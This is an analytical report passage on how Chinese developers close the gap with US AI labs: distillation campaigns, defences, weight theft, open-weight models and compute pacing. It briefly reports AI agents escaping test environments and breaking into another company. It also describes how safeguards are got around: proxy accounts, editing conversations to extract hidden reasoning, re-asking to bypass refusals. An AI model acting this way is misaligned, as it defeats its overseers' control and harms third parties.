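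How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the follower can see. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Someone with the teacher's weights can see all these probabilities and train the student to match them, by minimising

loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Customers of an AI service usually see only the text, so they can only train the student to make the chosen token more likely, with a loss of −log q(chosen token). Averaged over many answers the two losses are equal, but a single text contains much less information. Suppose the teacher gives "fever" a 60% chance of being the next word, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. The full probabilities show this immediately, while a customer would need dozens of answers to the same prompt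 to estimate it.

The follower can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A score contains less information than a full answer, but the student may find better answers than the teacher would have written, as long as the teacher can recognise them. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

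### What a student learns and what it still needs

Early attempts to copy chatbots by training on their answers were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual accuracy, and had hardly improved at tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. The researchers concluded that starting with a better base model would help more than training on more copied answers.

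Reasoning has proved easier to copy. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples made with R1, its own reasoning model, which is about twenty times as large. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples. Mathematics is a favourable case because a developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

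The most systematic evidence comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Some students predicted text better than their teachers. But a better teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which it made the student worse. They call this the capacity gap, and explain that a very strong teacher is too hard for a weak student to imitate. A follower therefore needs a fairly capable model of its own to benefit fully from the best teacher.

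These experiments gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, which Chinese developers don't get from Claude, and measured only how well the student predicted web text. They may be weak evidence of how well agent skills transfer through answers alone. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student with unlimited size and data ends up exactly as good as its teacher. To do better than its teacher, a follower has to add something, such as its own reinforcement learning or the best answers from several teachers.

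When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation for the same total. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. So distillation saves a follower compute largely because the leader has already trained the teacher.

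A follower still needs chips to pretrain its base model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If a follower collects 30 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or 60 billion tokens, training a model with 100 billion parameters on them takes about 3.6×10^22 operations. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9×10^24, or 250 times as many. Distillation saves little of this pretraining, but it saves more of the research that comes afterwards, because the teacher's answers already reflect what the leader learned from its experiments.

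Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, since distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because Claude produces its answers on chips that Anthropic owns or rents. The follower does need chips to train on those answers, but this training takes little compute in the example above. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader takes far more, because the student has to write many attempts at every task.

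### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies used proxy services that resold access from networks of fake accounts. Anthropic identified the customers from internet addresses, payment methods and other data about the requests, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect answers systematically.

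Larger figures followed. 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of distillation. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers. ThePrint gives Anthropic's new figure for Alibaba, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives Anthropic's figure for Moonshot.

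| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | As above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
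| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. That total combines only Anthropic's February and June figures, so it isn't separate evidence and leaves out the much larger numbers from September.

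Anthropic says that almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests over ten days were questions from Moonshot's own customers, which Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude before presenting the answers as Kimi's. This would improve Moonshot's product even if Moonshot never trained on the answers.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading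 because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before either of them. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't explain R1's original success. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their view that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

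China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own research. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on ordinary web data and hadn't intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That web data could still have included ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an argument that the United States is using the dispute to extend its domestic policy agenda abroad.

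No court has tested the claims. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a case.

### How much of China's progress this explains

The volumes show that Chinese developers value American models' answers, but not how much those answers improved their own models. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If he is right, distillation has roughly halved the lead.

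That is plausible. The 15-month lag predicted from a ninefold lead in compute is in the middle of Chhabra's range. But the lag predicted from the 3.5-fold lead between leading laboratories is only about 8 months, without any distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

The timing doesn't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up either. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's capability index that the best American model led the best Chinese model by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the gap grew while, by their account, distillation was widespread. American progress may have sped up, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP says the convergence doesn't prove that distillation caused it, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

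Other analysts emphasise those advances. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum, who says Chinese developers cut by about a factor of ten the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to all the others. They couldn't have learned this from Claude's answers, which don't show how the model computes them. But the campaigns targeted skills such as planning a long programming task, which more efficient attention doesn't teach a model. Chinese developers have probably relied on both distillation and advances of this kind.

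### Why a distiller stays behind

A follower can copy a model only after gaining access to it. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. The follower collects answers for six weeks, about as long as the Alibaba campaign disclosed in June lasted, then spends two months training and testing its own model. It releases that model in mid-June, three and a half months after the leader's release and five and a half months after the leader finished. By then the leader is probably well into developing its next model.

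Followers can shorten these steps, as MiniMax did when it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But they can't eliminate the steps, and the copy may still be worse than the original. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163. Distillation therefore explains how China could stay close behind for years without overtaking. It also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer expect the gap to shrink less if American developers slow down.

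This dependence could make a lead last, because the leader could end the copying by ending outside access. But the follower might not always need the leader's model. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. If distillation produces a model good enough to do AI research, the follower can continue with that model after losing access. Its progress would then depend more on how many chips it has to run the model and test its ideas, and distillation would not reduce its disadvantage in compute.

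### Blocking accounts

The leader's simplest defence is to shut down suspicious accounts. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped distillers. But the proxy services open new accounts just as quickly. One service ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing distillation with requests from ordinary customers.

The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of success in stopping distillation, because fewer accounts can do much more copying. In the campaign disclosed in June, each account linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day. In the September figures, fewer accounts, just over 3,500, reached a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Followers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this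 harder to stop than direct querying.

A leader that blocks more strictly loses customers. In July OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American rules allowed these sales. Anthropic refuses to sell to such subsidiaries, so it gives up that revenue, and it still has to deal with fake accounts. One company's defences are also of limited use alone, because a follower can switch to another American model of similar quality. The agencies therefore want competing developers to share information about suspects.

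The agencies also recommend secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, for example with less detailed reasoning. A distiller that doesn't notice will train on poor data and may waste an expensive training run. But customers whom the developer wrongly suspects will also get worse answers, with no way of knowing, and even customers who get normal answers may begin to doubt their quality.

### Hiding the reasoning

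Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to software developers, whose programs return it with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could still get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's servers now check that the conversation is unchanged. On the newest models, they also ignore reasoning that comes from an unrelated account, so a distiller can't easily continue its work after a ban.

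This seems to have helped a lot. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be another sign, since The Business Times attributed it partly to safeguards against distillation. It will be hard to tell how much these defences slow China down, because the American rule on remote access to chips began to apply just weeks after Anthropic announced its results.

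Even a 99% cut might leave enough exchanges to be useful. It would reduce the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba to about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used for its 32-billion-parameter student. The cut also covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. Customers still have to see the final answers, including working code, so a follower can train on those or use the teacher as a grader.

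The protections also cause problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations or change Claude's instructions halfway through. These programs now fail unless the developer adapts them or lets the server drop Claude's reasoning. Dropping it can make Claude write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that Anthropic's detection systems have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that customers may have to pay for requests that the systems wrongly block. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

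### Keeping the best models internal

A developer can most reliably stop competitors from querying a model by not selling access to it. All seven Chinese developers in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models, and none targeted Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted more tightly. Partial restrictions are less reliable. By July, rules already barred Chinese companies from buying direct access to Fable, but the agencies say Moonshot still obtained large amounts of data from Fable 5. A model that no outsider can query is still vulnerable to theft of its weights.

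A leader that withholds a model loses income that helps pay for its chips. If a model would normally be on sale for six months before a better one replaces it, a three-month delay halves its time on the market. Competitors may win the leader's customers, and if their models are equally good, Chinese developers can distil those models instead. The leader would then have lost revenue without protecting its lead. Another option is to sell only to a small group of trusted customers, but the leader would give up most of the market and still have to watch that group for leaks.

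The further ahead the leader is, the more reason it has to withhold access to its model. If no competitor sells anything similar, followers have no equally good model to copy. The leader may also gain more by using the model for its own research than by selling answers, especially if it has too few chips to do both. So the commercial pressure that makes distillation possible today could weaken as the lead grows, and a follower that relies on distillation would then lose access to the model when it was furthest behind.

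## Stolen, leaked and openly released model weights

A follower can get the leader's model by stealing its weights, finding a leaked copy or downloading weights that the developer published. It then has the whole model immediately, whereas distillation gives it an imperfect copy, months late.

### What weights and secret methods are worth

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief with a copy of the weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might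 be able to infer it from the weights.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that someone who steals a method rather than a model still needs chips, data and engineers to make use of it, but can then use it in every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that had stolen this technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but every language model it trained afterwards would have been much more useful.

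The two kinds of theft also go stale at different rates. Take a follower that is 14 months behind, eight because it has fewer chips and six because it learns the leader's methods late. Suppose it can use stolen methods immediately and doesn't develop a stolen model any further. Its lag in months would then be:

| What the follower steals | Right after the theft | 6 months later | 14 months later |
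|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All the leader's methods, once | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| All the leader's methods, continuously | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The best model's weights, once | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Stealing the leader's weights removes the follower's whole lag, but only for a moment. Continuous access to the leader's methods helps for as long as it lasts, but never removes the eight months of lag that come from having fewer chips. In practice, the follower would need months to train a model with stolen methods, which reduces their value. A follower that stole weights could keep training the model and might learn some of the leader's methods from it, so the benefit of the theft could last longer than the table shows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon somebody else discovers them or finds something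 better.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few closely watched servers, but a method may fit into a few sentences that many employees need to know. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a reported 2023 case in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

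### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in most of their standard operations |
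| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Adequate security would take far more investment than developers seemed likely to make. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

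Developers still seem to be well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. This is an outside estimate, but Anthropic's own goals are consistent with it. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims for strong protection against "most attackers" and gives no guarantee about future attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone.

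The models most worth stealing may also arrive before the defenses are ready. Anthropic plans to finish a major strengthening of its internal systems by July 2027, but it thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main work under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

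Outsiders want governments to speed up this security work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, the highest, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements. Meeting them would slow the leader down, so it may have to give up part of its lead to protect the rest. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect developers to restrict what researchers can tell each other and where they can travel.

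RAND counted one case before mid-2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The best-known incident of 2026 was less serious because it involved access to a model on Anthropic's own servers, which the company can cut off, rather than a copy of the model. A group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April through one of Anthropic's vendors (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but one security specialist thought thousands of people there could probably use it.

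The American agencies' September advisory, which The Next Web reported on, accused Chinese developers of distillation rather than of stealing weights. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might not notice the theft.

### A stolen model on a ninth of the chips

Suppose a follower with a ninth of the leader's chips steals its best model. Both now have equally good AI. If they use the same share of their chips to run it, the leader can run nine copies for every one of the follower's. If the shares differ, the ratio is:

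leader's copies / follower's copies = 9 × (leader's share / follower's share)

A follower that steals a model doesn't have to train it, so it might use all its chips to run it. If the leader runs the model on half of its chips, its advantage in the number of copies falls to 4.5 to 1. But the follower then does no research, so it falls another month behind every month unless it steals again.

A follower that steals the leader's model must still split its compute between running that model and developing better ones. Parrack considers a follower that puts half its compute into research. If the follower has one unit of compute and the leader has nine, the leader can match that research with half a unit and use the remaining 8.5 to run models. The follower has only 0.5 left, so the leader can run 17 times as many copies.

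The follower may be able to run even fewer copies than its number of chips suggests, because the weights don't include everything the leader knows about running the model efficiently. It would also struggle to make money from the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because it has too few chips and lacks OpenAI's economies of scale. The exception is a model the owner hasn't put on sale, since the thief might then be the only seller.

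### When a few copies are enough

Equal quality is enough when a task has to succeed only once. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a difficult cyberattack, which was Kimi K3's success rate in the British and American governments' simulated break-in. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^n

If each attempt at a cyberattack has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 give 99.5%. A leader that can afford 450 attempts therefore has almost no advantage over a follower that can afford 50. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long run in a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 50 would cost about $4,250. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated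 networks had no active defenders and a failed attempt might alert the target.

Running a few copies of a model doesn't take many chips. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights fit into the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Even a follower with a hundredth of the leader's chips could run a model of that size. So having more chips does little to protect the leader against a capability that is dangerous even in a few copies, such as help with designing a weapon, and the leader has to protect the weights or prepare defences.

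Running more copies of a model is a bigger advantage in work where each extra copy adds more output. In industry, nine times as many AI workers can serve up to nine times as many customers. Research benefits less from extra copies because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast.

Defending against cyberattacks also takes many copies of a model, since a country has to protect a huge number of systems and an attacker may need only one way in. Parrack thinks a nine-to-one advantage would let the United States put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields. This helps only if the defenders find weaknesses first and the owners of the systems fix them quickly. The follower also has many systems to protect but can run far fewer copies, so a stolen model might be more useful to it for attack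 than for defence.

### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as a leak, except that the developer chooses to do it and anyone can get a copy. China has embraced the practice, and researchers in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say the country is closing the gap with the United States. The leading open-weight models tested in 2026 included Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

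Open-weight models are only months behind closed models in cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, a leader that starts selling access to a dangerous capability can expect it to be available to everyone about half a year later. But AISI doesn't assume that open-weight models will match the larger jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 browser attacks, which suggests that matching those jumps may take longer.

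A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, monitor their use or ban users. Users can also remove most safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again.

The developer's lack of control over open weights also attracts legitimate users. A company can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. It may also save money. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

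In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire said nobody in Washington was pushing for a general ban and the debate was mostly about Chinese models.

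### Chinese models on American chips

Open weights also let a follower reach customers without having the chips to serve them. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so users need cloud chips, and American companies make almost all of those chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes how American-owned data centres around the world rent chips to companies that run models for others, and some of these companies offer Chinese models. At least 16 providers with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, sell access to DeepSeek's latest model.

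Bresnick and two co-authors see a contradiction in American policy. The government wants the world to use both American chips and American models, but exporting the chips helps Chinese models spread. As those models spread, Chinese developers gain users and revenue, and China gains influence, especially in poorer countries. The compute involved could be large compared with China's own supply. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, a tenth of it would nearly equal China's total.

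A compute lead is therefore a poor guide to whose models people will use, but a better one to how many AI workers each government can direct. When a copy of DeepSeek's model runs in an American data centre, whoever rents it decides what it does. China can't reassign that copy to weapons research or to defending Chinese networks, and the American provider can switch it off.

The November rule on remote access probably won't change this much, because it covers chips that serve Chinese companies, not American companies that run Chinese models. The US government could forbid American cloud providers to host such models, and in July it was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. But the weights are already public, so providers in other countries could keep running them on the chips they have.

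## What happens when chips do the research and the work

Until recently, a developer with more chips could run more experiments, but people had to design them and interpret the results. Once AI systems can do this too, a developer can use extra chips to run more AI researchers. The same applies to other work that people do at a computer, so a developer with more compute than its rivals also has more labour.

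This would weaken one of China's strengths. AI Futures Project notes that China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. For the sake of argument, it grants China a two- to fourfold advantage in research talent. A formula from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, shows what AI researchers would do to such an advantage. A developer's research labour L is:

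L = H + A × K / c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute that runs AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers, while H stays about the same.

Suppose the leader has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for 100 AI researchers. The follower has 2,000 human researchers but only a ninth of the chips, enough for 11 AI researchers, so it has nearly twice the leader's labour. If algorithms on both sides become 100 times better, the leader has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers, counting humans and AIs, and the follower about 3,100. After another hundredfold improvement, the leader is ahead by almost 9 to 1, and the follower's extra people hardly matter.

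The formula assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human researcher can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better AI does more research per chip and reduces the share of tasks that need a person.

The share of the work that people still have to do largely determines how much a compute lead helps. Suppose a project would take 100 days with people alone, and AI does its part of the work 90 times as fast for the leader and 10 times as fast for the follower. If people still have to do 20 days of the work, the leader needs 20.9 days and the follower 28, so a ninefold advantage in AI labour makes the leader only a third faster. If people have to do just one day of it, the leader needs 2.1 days and the follower 10.9.

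### Parrack's argument

Parrack applies this reasoning to the United States and China, and asks whether the United States could afford to slow its most advanced research for safety. The question has become a practical one. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Parrack has in mind something like a cap on the compute that developers spend on research, while they go on deploying AI as before. The argument has five premises:

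1. The United States has about nine times China's compute, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.
2. AI is now useful enough in AI research that compute supplies researchers as well as experiments.
3. Research doesn't divide perfectly among many workers, so 3.5 times the compute makes it perhaps 1.9 times as fast, if both sides' AI is equally good.
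4. Ordinary work divides much better, so nine times the compute gives nine times as many AI workers.
5. The United States can therefore match China's research with a small part of its compute and use the rest for other things.

If research speed grows as compute raised to some power λ, the 1.9 in the third premise means that 3.5^λ = 1.9, so λ = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Speed then grows roughly with the square root of compute, and doubling the speed takes about four times the chips. A ninefold lead would make research about three times as fast, but only if one American project had all the American chips and one Chinese project had all the Chinese ones.

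Economists call the reason for this "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time try some of the same ideas, and some steps have to wait for others. We can only guess how much this matters for AI researchers. A 3.5-fold lead makes research 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.3, and 2.7 times as fast if λ is 0.8.

The fourth premise is safer, though it assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips to run AI and that their models need the same compute per task. Parrack treats nine as roughly a minimum, because if China puts half its compute into research and the United States puts in the same amount, the ratio of compute left for AI workers rises to (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17.

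That calculation assumes that only one American developer matches China. If n developers each do so separately, the ratio becomes (9 − 0.5n) / 0.5, or 18 − n. With the older estimate of a 5 to 1 lead, it becomes 10 − n.

| American developers that each match China's research | Ratio of remaining compute at 9 to 1 | At 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |

So Parrack's conclusion still holds with several competing developers at a ratio of 9 to 1. At 5 to 1, however, having five developers cancels the United States' entire gain from China's research spending.

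If China's research were a single project, matching it would also take a larger share of each American developer's compute than Parrack suggests. OpenAI has roughly 13–20% of American compute, or 1.2 to 1.8 units if China has one, so matching half a unit of Chinese research compute would take 28–42% of OpenAI's total. The share is much smaller if each American developer only has to match the best Chinese one. If a Chinese developer has 1/3.5 of an American developer's compute and uses half of it for research, the American developer could match that research with a seventh of its own chips.

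In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical developer that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. By the square-root rule, its research would slow only to a little over half its former speed, while the compute serving customers would rise 2.7-fold. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

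Parrack also thinks a slower pace might lose less time than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents also escaped from their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't, which would greatly weaken the claim about research speed. OpenAI's 1.2 to 1.8 units would make its research only 1.1 to 1.35 times as fast as that of a Chinese project using all of China's chips. If OpenAI used half its compute to serve customers and the Chinese project served none, OpenAI's research would be 5–23% slower than China's.

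Pooling weakens the claim about AI workers much less. Chips that China moves into one research project can't also run AI workers in its factories, offices and armed forces, so China would have to choose between keeping up in research and having an AI workforce. It might reasonably choose research if it expected a breakthrough that made every later AI worker far more productive.

Another worry is that the United States slows down and its export controls then fail. Everything in Parrack's argument scales with the compute ratio. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a pause that relies on a ninefold lead needs controls that work throughout the pause. AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could determine whether the United States has a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, or a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond.

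The United States might also misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. As a margin of safety, Parrack suggests that American developers spend perhaps twice as much on research as China, which by the square-root rule would make their research about 1.4 times as fast. If China got three months ahead anyway, an American developer that went back to working 1.9 times as fast as China would catch up in a little over three months.

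But the 1.9 figure applies only when both sides' AI is equally good, and here China's would be better. If China's AI did 3.5 times as much research per chip, a leading American developer would have no speed advantage. That would be an enormous jump at today's pace of progress, but perhaps not once AI was improving itself quickly, so the argument for pacing is strongest before then.

### When the feedback loop widens a lead

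CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the advantages of having the most compute to reinforce themselves, since the leading country can train better systems, run more of them and do more experiments. Automated research would strengthen this effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better algorithms affect further progress. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the searching. An early example of AI doing this searching is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

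Whitfill and Wu put both effects in one equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the research effort that a developer gets from its compute and labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is the penalty for working in parallel. If AI researchers can easily replace other inputs, F grows in step with A, and progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. With Parrack's λ of about 0.5, that would require φ to be above 0.5. Nobody has measured φ well. A heavier penalty for parallel work (a lower λ) makes an explosion less likely and the leader's extra chips less useful.

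To see the effect on a lead, suppose that each generation of AI improves on the last by the same proportion. Suppose also that both sides start level, neither copies the other, and the leader always works 1.9 times as fast. If the leader's first generation takes 6 months, the follower's takes 11.4.

| How long each new generation takes | Leader finishes its fourth | Follower finishes its fourth | Generations the follower has finished when the leader finishes its fourth |
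|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as the one before | Month 90 | Month 171 | 3 |
| The same time | Month 24 | Month 46 | 2 |
| Half as long | Month 11 | Month 21 | 0 |

The leader has the same speed advantage in every row. When progress slows, the follower is 81 months behind but only one generation behind. When progress speeds up, the follower is only 10 months behind, but the leader finishes four generations before the follower finishes one. The feedback loop can therefore make a lead much shorter in months but much larger in what the AI can do. No developer could keep halving the time per generation forever, but a few halvings might be enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

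Copying could greatly shrink the lead. Suppose the follower in the last row steals the leader's fourth generation in month 11. If the halving continued, the leader would finish the process in month 12 and the follower about three weeks later, instead of almost 11 months later. A developer whose AI improves itself this fast therefore has more to lose from one theft than any developer today, though a three-week lead might still matter at that speed.

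### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

These effects could be small if ideas are easy to generate but testing them takes a lot of compute. A developer with a million brilliant AI researchers and no spare chips for experiments would accumulate ideas it couldn't test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other possible shortages, including human labour for the tasks AI can't do, compute for training, and data.

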